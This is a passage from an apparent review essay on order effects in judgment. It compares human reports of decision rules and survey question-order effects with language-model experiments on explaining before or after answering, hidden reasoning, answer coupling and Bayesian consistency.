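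The researchers also described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the scientists expected a correlation of 0.44, and senior faculty expected only 0.32. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three scientists. However, the scientists' prediction that 36% of people would report the method correctly was almost exactly right.

Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely source of the participants' advantage, but they can't rule out that people relied on what they already knew about themselves. A woman who has always hated small flats could report a high weight for size without remembering how she chose. If people had relied on such knowledge, those with more experience of choosing homes or films should have reported more accurately, but they did not.

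The instructions may also have contributed, because they told people at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices. After ten choices, someone might have thought "I'm going by size" and then followed that rule for the other 90. Her report would then be accurate only because she had noticed the rule and stuck to it. Comparing these people with a group that didn't get this instruction would show how much it mattered.

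### Why both kinds of result can be right

Morris and colleagues asked people about attributes they had seen in a table 100 times, and listed those attributes again when asking for the report. The shoppers had to explain a single choice influenced by position, which nobody would think of as a reason. Position may have influenced some people in the home studies too, but it was not among the nine attributes. The researchers varied it at random and excluded anyone who picked the same side more than 80% of the time. A person could therefore know very well that she cared more about size than kitchens without knowing that she also tended to pick the home on the left.

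When the photographs are swapped, people can't be remembering why they chose, so they infer an answer from what is in front of them. That answer seems to feel like any other. The observers in Morris and colleagues' studies also had to infer reasons, and they did fairly well. People probably remember some of their reasons and infer the rest without noticing which is which. If so, explanations given after a judgment should be most reliable for repeated choices between options with clearly labelled attributes, and least reliable for a quick choice between two faces.

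### Reports that change later choices

A report given after a choice may still affect later choices, as may a confidence rating given after a decision. To detect this, researchers need choices made after the report and a comparison group that has not reported. Morris and colleagues collected no choices after the reports. In the experiments with swapped photographs, people chose again, but no group received a swapped face without having to explain it. Chen and Risen's control isolates the effect of choosing, not of explaining. Simon and colleagues had every student rate the arguments before the verdict, so they can't tell whether the ratings affected it.

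Lee and Holyoak come closest to testing whether stating a reason first changes a choice. One of their groups chose snacks without rating them at the same time, and comparing that group's choices with those of people who rated the snacks and then chose could reveal an effect of rating. But rating two snacks is not the same as stating what one looks for in a snack.

Morris and colleagues' method, which researchers have since adapted to language models, could be changed to test whether reporting weights affects later choices. Participants would report their weights halfway through a series of choices, while a comparison group did a filler task instead. Suppose a woman's early choices imply a weight of 0.8 for size, but she reports 0.5, and her later choices imply 0.6. If similar people in the filler group stay at 0.8, reporting has probably lowered her weight by 0.2. A researcher who compared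 her report only with her later choices would find an error of 0.1, but the error was 0.3 for the earlier choices she was asked to explain. Estimating weights separately for each half would take more than 100 choices per person, since Morris and colleagues needed about 100 to estimate them once.

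## Explanation first or answer first in language models

In most experiments that ask a language model the same question in both orders, the model sees the whole case before it explains anything. Explaining first is therefore like the manager giving her reasons with the file open, rather than setting her criteria beforehand. The women in the poster study also gave their reasons after seeing what they were judging.

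### The two orders as probabilities

Write x for the question, r for the explanation and a for the answer. A model that explains first samples an explanation, then an answer that depends on it:

p(r | x) × p(a | x, r).

A model that answers first samples an answer from the question alone, then an explanation that depends on that answer:

p(a | x) × p(r | x, a).

Suppose a model has to decide whether to interview the applicant with good references and a gap between jobs. When it explains first, it writes about the gap 60% of the time and then says Yes with probability 0.3. The other 40% of the time it writes about the references and then says Yes with probability 0.9. The share of Yes answers is

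0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54.

When the model answers before explaining, it answers Yes 80% of the time. The explanation that follows is about the references in 90% of Yes cases and about the gap in 95% of No cases.

| Explanation and answer | Explanation first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| References, Yes | 36% | 72% |
| Gap, Yes | 18% | 8% |
| References, No | 4% | 1% |
| Gap, No | 42% | 19% |
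| All Yes answers | 54% | 80% |

The order changes the explanations as well as the answers. The references appear in 40% of explanations in one order and 73% in the other.

If both columns came from a single consistent set of probabilities, multiplying in either order would give the same table, and the model would answer Yes 54% of the time even when it answered first. But training doesn't guarantee that a model's immediate answers match the average of the answers it would reach after explaining. The instructions also differ between the orders, so x is not quite the same in the two formulas, and some of the difference may come from the instruction rather than the explanation.

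Answers also differ by chance. Two answer-first runs of this model would disagree in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases, while an answer-first run and an explanation-first run would disagree in about 48%. Two-thirds of that 48% would have occurred without changing the order, so the 48% figure alone would overstate how many answers the order changed.

### Support for affordable housing

Cai and colleagues compared both orders with answers given without an explanation. Three models answered as American residents with a given political party and housing situation. They rated their support for an affordable-housing project and chose how to vote on it, both when it was an eighth of a mile from home and when it was two miles away. Each of 90 matched sets of prompts came in three formats: the choices alone, each choice followed by a brief explanation, and a brief explanation followed by each choice. Each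 set had four answers per format, so each order gives 360 comparisons with the choice alone.

| Model | Agreement, choice first | Agreement, explanation first | Less supportive after explaining | More supportive after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% | 15.3% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% | 35.3% | 0.0% |

Cai and colleagues don't report a second run of the choice-alone format, so we don't know how often each model's choices would have changed on a repeat. The best substitute is the choice-first arm, which differs from the choice-alone answers only through random sampling and any effect of the prompt's request for an explanation. Its rate of disagreement with those answers is therefore a rough upper limit on the sampling noise.

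For Qwen and Gemma that ceiling is very low, so noise can't account for much of the change. All of Gemma's roughly 127 changed answers moved toward less support. On a four-point scale, Gemma's average answer fell by 0.36 points and Qwen's by 0.16.

Phi-4's results are harder to interpret. Its answers differed from its direct choices 20.6% of the time when it chose first and 29.7% when it explained first, so as much as two-thirds of the second figure may be noise. But in the study's main experiment, its answers did not vary in at least half of the combinations of party, housing situation and question. That would be surprising if sampling alone changed a fifth of its answers, so asking it to explain its choice afterward may have had some effect.

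Phi-4's answers changed almost equally in both directions after it explained first, and its average moved by only 0.01 points. This could be reactivity that cancels out in the average, as with the managers who wrote "reliability" and "initiative", or it could be random variation. Repeating the explanation-first arm with the explanation held fixed would show how much of the variation depends on which explanation the model wrote.

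Explanations written before the choice mentioned distance more often than explanations written after it, by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 34 for Phi-4 and 14 for Gemma. Perhaps the models mention distance because it is easy to name, and then give it more weight, as with the humour of the cat poster. But Cai and colleagues did not test whether mentioning distance changed the choice, and they had no filler arm.

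### Agreement between orders as a test

The idea of testing models by comparing the two orders goes back at least to *Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024). Several models of the time answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, then justified that answer. Xie noticed that a model could get this right when it reasoned first and wrong when it answered first, and proposed measuring how often the two answers agree. In a pilot with GPT-3.5 turbo, the two answers contradicted each other on 7 of 30 questions.

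In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) applied the same measure to two small models that read images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. They argue that if an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning, moving it should hardly change the answer.

This is doubtful in both directions. A model that uses its explanation may well change its answer when the explanation comes first. A model can also give the same answers in both orders while ignoring the explanation, as LLaVA nearly did in one of the tests. Given a caption and two images, it almost always chose the first image, so it was right about 95% of the time when the first image was the match and 0.8% of the time when the second was, whether it explained or answered first.

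Qwen-VL's results on the same task show a different problem.

| Correct image | Qwen-VL accuracy, explanation first | Qwen-VL accuracy, answer first |
|---|---|---|
| First | 71.5% | 42.5% |
| Second | 55.5% | 82.5% |
| Average | 63.5% | 62.5% |

The order made almost no difference to average accuracy, but it changed the model's leaning toward one position. When every reply named one of the two images, Qwen-VL chose the first image 58% of the time if it explained first and 30% if it answered first. Its explanations are about what the pictures show, so nobody reading them would have guessed this.

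In another task, the models judged whether a picture supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. On contradictions, Qwen-VL's F1 score was 79.2 when it explained first and 52.1 when it answered first. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses contradictions or reports them where there are none. Qwen-VL gave the same answer in both orders in only 58.1% of these cases. Some of the disagreement probably arose because Qwen-VL broke the required format more often when it explained first, and the scoring program then couldn't extract an answer.

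Liang and colleagues next trained both models on correct answers with matching explanations, in both orders. On contradictions, Qwen-VL's scores rose to 87.4 and 88.4, and agreement between the orders rose to 93.5%. LLaVA's agreement rose from 63.5% to 92.4%.

Training also taught the models the right answers, which can raise agreement even if the answers are no more closely tied to the explanations. A comparison group trained on answers alone would have shown what the explanations added. On the image-matching tasks, where there were only 800 training examples, Qwen-VL's agreement rose on two tasks and fell on two. Trained models could also still contradict themselves. When asked what some orange vehicles at an airport were for, LLaVA correctly answered "air traffic" but then explained that they were passenger shuttles.

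### Explaining before steering

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, studied a model that drives a car. It reads a camera image, for example of an underground car park, and decides which way to turn to find the exit. They trained separate versions to decide without explaining, to explain and then decide, and to decide and then explain. They trained another version on an equal mixture of the two orders with explanations and tested it in each.

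| Training | Order when tested | Score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | Decision only | 73.49 |
| Explanation first | Explanation first | 72.14 |
| Decision first | Decision first | 74.50 |
| Both orders | Explanation first | 71.71 |
| Both orders | Decision first | 74.04 |

The first three rows compare models with different weights, so their differences may come from training. The last two rows come from one model, which scored 2.3 points lower when it explained first. Lin and colleagues also tested two other models, without further training, on three sets of questions about videos. In all six comparisons, the models scored higher when they answered first, by 1.1 to 4.1 points. One of these models was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which did much better on contradictions when it explained first, so whether explaining first helps evidently depends on the task as well as the model.

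To test whether the explanation controls the decision, Lin and colleagues replaced the model's own explanation with a fixed one that always ended in a right turn. The score fell from 72.14 to 11.84. In a second test, they kept the model's description of the scene and reversed only the directions it recommended, so that a left-turn sign became a reason to turn right. The score was 16.80.

The second result is weaker evidence than they claim that the model follows the reasoning rather than merely matching words, because the explanations usually end by stating the decision. A model that copied the last stated direction into its answer would produce the same collapse. In that case, the model would have made its decision when it wrote the end of the explanation, and the official answer would only repeat it. Before counting such a reply as explanation first, an experimenter should check where the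 answer first appears, because it may be in the opening sentence, with the rest of the explanation written to support it.

Training in both orders seems to have made the model's decisions depend less on its explanations. Lin and colleagues measured how far the log-probability of the correct decision fell when they blanked out the explanation. For the model trained only to explain first, it fell by 1.81 on average, which cut the probability to about a sixth. For the model trained on both orders, it fell by 0.31, which cut the probability by about a quarter. Two models can therefore give the same kind of reply in the same order but depend on their explanations to very different degrees.

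### When the answer comes first both times

In Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, by contrast, order hardly mattered. Their models labelled a text, for example as hate speech or not, copied out the words that supported the label, and explained it. When the researchers reversed the last two steps, the models cited mostly the same evidence, with an average overlap of 0.87. (This is the number of items cited in both orders divided by the number cited in either, so 13 shared items out of 15 would give 0.87.)

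This doesn't conflict with the other results, because the label came first both times. In symbols, with e for the evidence, the comparison was between

p(a | x) × p(e | x, a) × p(r | x, a, e)

and

p(a | x) × p(r | x, a) × p(e | x, a, r).

The explanation could not influence the answer. It could influence only which words the model quoted, and even that influence was limited, because the model had already chosen a label and had to copy one to three short passages from the text.

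The study does give good evidence that instructions about an explanation can affect what a model writes before the explanation. The models read texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali, and explained their labels either in the same language or in English. They copied evidence from the text before they wrote the explanation, yet the language of the explanation affected which evidence they chose. With Hindi texts in one task, removing Qwen's cited evidence changed its label 72% of the time when it was to explain in Hindi and 46% when it was to explain in English. Accuracy never differed by more than one percentage point between the two explanation languages. The instruction about language was in the context from the start, so it could affect everything the model wrote. In the same way, a request for an explanation could affect an answer that comes before the explanation.

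### Reasons before and after a moral choice

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, examined the content of the models' reasons. They gave a wide range of models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups of people. The groups varied in size, age, sex, fitness and social status. In one condition the models reasoned step by step before choosing, and in the other they chose first and then gave their reasoning.

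Another model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds. Eight appeal to consequences, such as saving the most lives or saving the people who will contribute most in future. The other eight appeal to duties or rules, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. The share of reasons in the first group minus the share in the second gives a score between −1 and 1. The score averaged 0.052 for reasons written before the choice and 0.230 for reasons written after it. If every reason falls into one of the two groups, about 53% appealed to consequences beforehand and 62% afterwards. On average, the earlier reasons were split almost evenly between the two groups, although Samway and colleagues describe them as mainly about duties.

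Models also saved the larger group more often when they reasoned first (0.79 compared with 0.64, where 1 means always). It seems odd that the models that saved more lives appealed less to consequences, but the way the reasons were sorted partly explains this. A model that saves five criminals instead of one doctor because all lives are equal has given a reason of duty, while one that saves the doctor for the sake of her future patients has appealed to consequences.

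It also means the two sets of reasons are partly reasons for different choices. If models that choose first save the doctor more often, their explanations will mention her contribution more often, even if the timing has no direct effect on how models explain a given choice. Comparing only replies with the same choice in the same dilemma would separate the two effects. The study also had no judgment-only arm, so either order may have changed the choices.

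Across models, reasons written before the choice were also more closely related to how often a model saved the larger group than reasons written afterward. Samway and colleagues suggest that the earlier reasons therefore give a more faithful picture of how models decide. That may be true of decisions made after writing reasons, but as with the manager who wrote "reliability" first, a close match doesn't show how the model chooses when it writes no reasons.

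Reasons written before a choice don't always favor duty, either. Samway and colleagues compared six reasoning models with similar ordinary ones. The reasoning models were asked only for a decision, yet they appealed to consequences more than their counterparts in five of the six pairs and chose to save the larger group more often in all six.

### When writing out reasons lowers accuracy

Nobody can say whether the changed answers to moral dilemmas are better. On questions with right answers, writing out reasoning first usually helps, but not always. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, explaining first raised the score of a driving model with hardly any training in driving by about five points, but lowered the score of a well-trained version by more than one. Training the second model on shorter explanations that left out irrelevant details of the scene slightly more than made up for the loss,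 so the content of the explanations caused at least part of it.

*SyntaxBench* (2026) tested questions about the letters in words. Qwen3.6-27B did better on some of these with its reasoning switched off, especially at recognizing palindromes. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. But a version of DeepSeek-R1, which always reasons, scored over 99% on two of the tasks, so reasoning about letters isn't inherently harmful. On the common-sense questions in *BrainBench* (2026), longer reasoning helped models understand what a speaker meant in a social situation. It hurt on some trick questions and on everyday physics, where models sometimes changed a correct first answer to a wrong one.

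*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then falls. This pattern doesn't show that longer reasoning causes errors, because a hard task may lead a model both to write more and to fail. Limiting the length gives better evidence. *To Think or Not To Think, that is The Question* (2026) did this with questions about what other people believe. Long reasoning was associated with wrong answers, and capping it reduced the problem, so the extra reasoning caused some of the errors.

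The same study found that models worked backwards from the answer options, looking for a way to justify one of them instead of working out the answer. They did better when they had to reach an answer first and then match it to the options. Explaining before answering therefore gives less protection against this kind of justification when the possible answers are already visible. Having a manager set her criteria before she sees the applicants serves a similar purpose.

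### Reasoning before the visible reply

Suppose a manager spends an afternoon writing notes on an applicant, then fills in a form with the rating on the first line and the reasons below. Anyone who saw only the form would think she had rated first. Reasoning models routinely produce replies like this. With h for the hidden reasoning, a reply that prints the answer first comes from

p(h | x) × p(a | x, h) × p(r | x, h, a).

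When a model reasons before it replies, an answer placed before the visible explanation still comes after the hidden reasoning, which may contain a rule, a list of reasons or a complete draft of the reply. Putting the explanation first may then change little, because the model may already have settled both. An experimenter who found no order effect in such a model could not conclude that reasoning has no effect on its answers.

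Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, varied the hidden reasoning instead. Five models judged 100 moral scenarios with reasoning on and with it off (for Gemini, at its minimum). The visible reply always gave the verdict first, then named an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism, and gave reasons. Each model judged each scenario three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority answers between modes.

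| Model | Average hidden reasoning, in tokens | Verdicts that changed | Framework labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Madur concludes that reasoning changes how models label their judgments more often than it changes the judgments. That may be right, but models chose from six labels and only two verdicts, so the labels had more ways to change. The changes are also hard to distinguish from noise. When a model answered each scenario three times in the same mode, its verdicts differed in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and its labels in 4 to 22, depending on the model and mode. Taking the majority of the three answers reduces this noise without removing it.

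Over all 100 scenarios, the models agreed about as much with reasoning on as with it off. On the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed with reasoning off, the average number of agreeing pairs of models, out of ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.7 with reasoning on. But Madur selected those scenarios for their disagreement, some of which was probably due to chance and would not have recurred anyway.

Claude's steady verdicts are weak evidence of what longer reasoning would do, since 33 tokens is only a sentence or two. All five models date from April 2026 or earlier, and these rates may not hold for the stronger models released since. Madur also kept the order of the visible explanation and answer fixed. Testing whether that order still matters after hidden reasoning would require trying both orders, with and without hidden reasoning.

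Experimenters can't get some models to answer without reasoning first. Madur used Gemini 3 Flash because the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro could not run with its reasoning turned down to the minimum. With such a model, an experimenter can only record how many reasoning tokens came before each reply.

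## How one answer changes the next, in surveys and in language models

In September 1997, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and his vice president, Al Gore, were honest and trustworthy. Half the respondents heard the Clinton question first, and half heard the Gore question first. The table shows how many said yes.

| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

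Gore led Clinton by 18 points when each man was judged by the people asked about him first, and by 3 points when each was judged by the people asked about him second. Coming after the other man seems to have helped Clinton and hurt Gore.

The poll didn't ask people for a rule, but it raises the same problem as a rule report because something they said or heard earlier changed a later judgment. A yes or no is also much simpler than a paragraph about good employees. Researchers can make exact predictions about it, and with a language model they can replace it with the opposite answer without changing the rest of the conversation.

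### The QQ equality

Someone who answers both questions either gives the same answer twice or gives two different answers. The QQ equality, short for "quantum question", holds that the chance of two different answers is the same in both orders:

P(Clinton yes, then Gore no) + P(Clinton no, then Gore yes) = P(Gore yes, then Clinton no) + P(Gore no, then Clinton yes).

In the Gallup poll, according to Kang, the chance that a person gave different answers about the two men was 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other. The order therefore almost entirely affected how many people said yes to both questions and how many said no to both. The share who gave different answers equals Clinton's share of yes answers plus Gore's, minus twice the share who said yes to both. This implies that about 44% called both men honest and 34% called neither honest when Clinton came first, compared with about 51%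 and 26% when Gore came first.

The equality comes from a model by Zheng Wang and Jerome Busemeyer that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement, though it doesn't require the brain to be a quantum device. In the model, answering one question changes the state of mind in which a person answers the next. Probability theory alone doesn't require the equality, since different people answered in each order. The model has no parameters to adjust to make the equality fit, so the data could easily have refuted it. Wang and other colleagues later checked 72 datasets, mostly from national surveys, and found that the equality held closely.

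### Repeating the first answer

Kang proves that a much more ordinary process also always satisfies the equality. In this process, people repeat their first answer with some fixed probability, and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first.

Say that people repeat themselves 30% of the time, and that 50% say yes to question A and 70% to question B when each comes first. In second place, the shares of yes answers are

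B after A: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

A after B: 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56.

Each question has moved toward the other, as Clinton and Gore did. The two answers can differ only when someone doesn't repeat herself, so the chance of disagreement is

A first: 0.7 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.35

B first: 0.7 × (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.35.

Both brackets give the chance that two independent answers would differ, which is the same whichever question comes first.

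Repetition can come close to the Gallup figures. If people repeat their first answer 40% of the time, Clinton should get 57% when asked about second and Gore 61%, almost exactly as observed. The predicted share of people who answer differently about the two men is too high, at 30% instead of 22%, but that calculation treats opinions of the two as unrelated. If half the public would call Clinton honest 75% of the time and Gore 90%, and the other half 25% and 46%, the figures for the second question stay the same and the share who answer differently falls to 23% in both orders. Kang also proves that a mixture of groups that each satisfy the equality satisfies it too, provided that the same mixture gets each order. Party loyalty and some reluctance to change one's answer could therefore explain the poll on their own.

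Repetition can't explain all 72 datasets, however. It always moves answers to the second question toward answers to the first, and moves them more when the two start further apart. Wang and colleagues looked for this relation and found a correlation of only 0.04. In some pairs, the first question presumably moves answers to the second away from answers to the first, as when a scandal about one politician makes another look honest by comparison.

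The equality can also fail for ordinary reasons. If people in the example repeat a yes 40% of the time but a no only 20%, disagreement is 37% when A comes first and 33% when B does. With 500 people in each order, the standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so a single poll usually wouldn't detect the difference. Finding that the equality holds in one survey is therefore weak evidence about how the first answer affected the second, and even finding it in 72 surveys is consistent with more than one explanation.

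### A model that is nearly always certain

Kang applied the test to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, using 18 pairs of questions, including the pair about Clinton and Gore. Kang asked the first question, recorded the probability of each answer, inserted each answer in turn as the model's reply, and then asked the second question. This gives the probability of all four combinations of answers without sampling. With differences of up to 0.02 between the orders allowed, the equality held for 5 of the 18 pairs.

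This difference from people is less clear than it looks, because the model was nearly certain of its answers on 17 of the 18 pairs, meaning that one answer had a probability above 0.99 in over half of the measurements for the pair. Telling the model to answer as an average American adult in the year of the survey hardly helped, since it was still nearly certain on 7 of the 8 pairs tested that way.

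The chance that a model's two answers differ is 1 if it always says yes and then no, and 0 if it always says yes twice. With answers this consistent, the difference in that chance between the two question orders can only be −1, 0 or 1, and a single reversed answer decides whether the equality holds. Because every probability is 0 or 1, such data can't show whether a model repeats its answer at a rate in between, such as 30% of the time.

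One pair of questions shows that the equality can hold despite a large order effect. In one order, the model answered no to both questions with probability near 1. In the other, it answered yes to both with probability 0.39 and no to both with probability 0.61. The equality held because the two answers almost never differed in either order, yet changing the order moved the chance of a yes by 39 percentage points on each question.

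Intermediate figures can also mislead. For most pairs, the model had to answer A or B. Kang ran each of these pairs twice, swapping which letter stood for which option, and averaged the results. For Clinton and Gore, the difference in disagreement between the orders was −0.56 with one lettering and +0.92 with the other, so the average of 0.18 hides two large differences in opposite directions. In four of the 13 lettered pairs, swapping the letters changed whether the equality held.

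In a national survey, answers vary because people differ. One model with one prompt is more like a single respondent with firm opinions, so researchers need to screen for near-certain answers before interpreting an order-effect test.

### Changing one word of the conversation

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied how one answer affects the next in 22 open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Armstrong measured the effect as a shift in log-odds, which is measurable even when a model is close to certain. Nineteen of the models were instruction-tuned, and three were base models, trained only to predict text.

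The questions were about 120 things, 30 from each of four domains: activities, foods, animals and social groups such as lawyers or nurses. Each domain had six yes-or-no questions. For chess, they included whether it is a sport, whether it is an art form and whether it is mainly a hobby. Any of the six can come first and any of the other five second, which gives 30 ordered pairs of questions for each thing and 3,600 in total.

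In the main version, a system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. Armstrong then asked the first question, inserted Yes or No as the model's reply, and asked the second. The two conversations differed in exactly one token. The coupling is the resulting difference in the log-odds of Yes on the second question:

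coupling = log-odds(second answer, after Yes) − log-odds(second answer, after No).

For example, suppose a model gives a 40% probability that chess is mainly a hobby after saying that chess is a sport, and 60% after saying that it is not. The log-odds are about −0.41 and 0.41, so the coupling is about −0.81. A positive coupling would mean that giving one answer to the first question makes the model more likely to answer the second with the same word.

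In the Gallup poll, nobody could separate the effect of answering the first question from the effect of hearing it. Coupling measures only the effect of the answer, because the model has read the first question in both conversations. It therefore leaves out any effect of the question itself. If a question about sport made the model more likely to call chess a hobby whichever answer it had given, the coupling would be zero even though order mattered.

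Changing the first answer moved the probability of a Yes on the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, ignoring direction. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the average was 71 points. The shifts varied widely around these averages because, when asked the second question alone, the instruction-tuned models gave one answer a probability of at least 99% in about two-thirds of the pairs tested.

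The direction of the effect varied even more. The share of pairs with positive coupling ranged from 12% in one model to 100% in another. Negative coupling can be consistent, since someone who calls a tomato a fruit has a good reason not to call it a vegetable. But five of the six questions about social groups ask for a favourable opinion, such as whether most lawyers are honest, trustworthy or competent. Pairs of these questions make up about 17% of the total, and a consistent respondent would show positive coupling on all of them. The model with only 12% positive pairs almost certainly showed negative coupling on some, meaning that it became less likely to give a favourable opinion of a group after already giving one.

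### What the first answer leaves behind

As a model processes each token, each layer of the network in turn updates an internal state, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. For each question, Armstrong recorded this state at the answer token in a conversation containing only that question, once when the answer was Yes and once when it was No. Subtracting the No state from the Yes state gives a direction in the space of possible states, which Armstrong calls the question's commitment direction.

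The cosine of two directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the states had only two numbers, the directions (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a cosine of

(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

Armstrong compared the cosine of each pair of questions with their coupling, using things that had played no part in choosing which layer to examine. The rank correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models and tended to be higher in larger ones. Part of the correlation arises because similarly worded questions have similar directions. After allowing for wording and for the similarity of the model's states before it answered, the correlations still ranged from 0.27 to 0.68. The correlation was close to zero in most of the networks that Armstrong gave random weights instead of trained ones.

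Armstrong describes the directions as predicting both the sign and the size of the coupling, but a rank correlation shows only that couplings tend to be higher when the directions are more alike. The couplings could follow that pattern perfectly and still all be negative.

The better evidence comes from changing the state directly. Armstrong averaged the directions of many questions into one shared direction, then removed it by replacing the state's position along that direction with its average position on ordinary text. If the position was 5 and the average was 1, it became 1, and the rest of the state stayed the same. Doing this at every token, over a range of layers, left at most 17% of the coupling in any model. Removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models left at least 75%, so the effect of the first answer seems to pass through this one shared direction.

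It is less clear that the direction represents a commitment, because removing it also changed how some models answered a single question with nothing before it. Even with a gentler procedure that left the first token unchanged, Qwen3-1.7B kept the same answer to only 60% of such questions and Qwen3-4B to 66%, although 16 of the 19 instruction-tuned models did so for at least 90%. Armstrong accepts that the direction carries part of a general leaning toward yes or no.

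The gentler version, which spares the first token, also helps rule out the possibility that the coupling vanished only because the model had stopped working. Removing the direction everywhere made Gemma-2-27B's perplexity on ordinary text about 15 times higher, and higher perplexity means worse prediction. When the first token was spared, perplexity rose by only 10% in that model and by at most 1.3% in the other 18.

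Armstrong also inserted the models' first answers, so when a model is nearly certain, half of its conversations must contain an answer it would hardly ever give. The experiment has no condition in which someone else in the conversation gives the same answer. The effect may therefore come from any recent Yes or No in the context, whoever wrote it, and have little to do with a model staying consistent with its own answer.

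### Why the same answer can push either way

The effect of an earlier answer depends on how far it moves the state along the shared direction and on how the second question responds to such a move. As a rough approximation,

coupling ≈ movement × response.

If the first answer moves the state by 2 units and each unit raises the second question's log-odds by 0.5, the coupling is 1. If each unit instead lowers the log-odds by 0.5, the same 2-unit move gives a coupling of −1.

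Armstrong measured the response by pushing the state a fixed distance along the direction and recording how the second answer changed. In 19 of the 20 models tested this way, the response predicted the coupling fairly well, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.95. The size of the movement hardly predicted the coupling. Whether an earlier Yes encourages or discourages a later one therefore depends mainly on the second question and how the model handles it.

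Instruction tuning changes this. The table shows the share of questions for which a push toward Yes made a Yes less likely.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B, later release | 0% | 96% |

The last two rows start from the same base model, so the difference between 14% and 96% must come from the later training. Armstrong doesn't identify what in that training caused it. Three base models is also a small number, and the rise to 14% is small given how much the figure varied between samples of questions.

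A system prompt can have a similar effect without further training. The later Qwen3-4B release had positive coupling on only 12% of pairs when it answered as a survey respondent, but on 81% when the prompt called it a helpful assistant. Attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, explain some of the reversal. The ten heads that contributed most to the effect under the survey prompt had the opposite effect under the assistant prompt. The similarity of the directions still predicted which pairs had higher couplings.

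Armstrong tried both prompts on five other models and found smaller changes. Mostly the same heads were active under both prompts, and the share of positive pairs changed by at most about 17 percentage points. A complete reversal may therefore be rare, but it happened in the only model that Kang tested. A new prompt also had a large effect in Kang's experiment, where telling the model to answer as an American adult in 1979 moved the difference in disagreement on one pair of questions from −0.01 to −1.00.

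An experimenter therefore can't correct for order effects by assuming that a model's earlier answers make its later ones more consistent, since the effect might reverse with the next release or a small change to the prompt. It is unknown whether this also holds for the strongest current models, because Armstrong's method needs access to a model's internal state, and the Qwen3 models that could reason before answering were tested with reasoning turned off.

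### Stating probabilities in a different order

A number stated earlier can also affect a later one, even when the two have a fixed mathematical relation. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a problem that Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji had given to people in 2019. A man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model first estimates the chance that the man is the doctor (the prior). It is then told that the man, or in other runs the woman, recently performed surgery, and estimates the chances again (the posterior). The model also estimates the likelihoods, which are the percentages of doctors and of nurses of that sex who perform surgery.

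Bayes' rule says what the posterior should be, given the other numbers. If someone puts the prior at 70%, and thinks that 60% of male doctors and 15% of male nurses perform surgery, then on learning that the man did so she should be

0.7 × 0.6 / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.15) = 0.90,

or 90% sure that he is the doctor. If she thinks that no nurse ever performs surgery, she should be completely sure.

Half of the respondents estimated the likelihoods last, so their priors and posteriors are a baseline, given before any question about likelihoods. The other half estimated the likelihoods first. The data come from 294 people and 420 runs of each model. In the table, the posterior is the average probability that the person who performed surgery is the doctor.

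| | Prior, likelihoods last | Prior, likelihoods first | Posterior, likelihoods last | Posterior, likelihoods first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 73% | 87% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 71% | 97% | 100% |

In every run, Claude gave 0% as the share of nurses who perform surgery, which makes 100% the only correct posterior. It gave 100% every time when it had already stated the likelihoods, and usually a little less when it hadn't. Stating the likelihoods first therefore made its posterior consistent with them, much as writing "reliability" made the manager's rating consistent with her rule. GPT-4o also gave 0% for nurses in 99% of runs, but stating the likelihoods first moved its posterior further from 100%, so having a premise in the context doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

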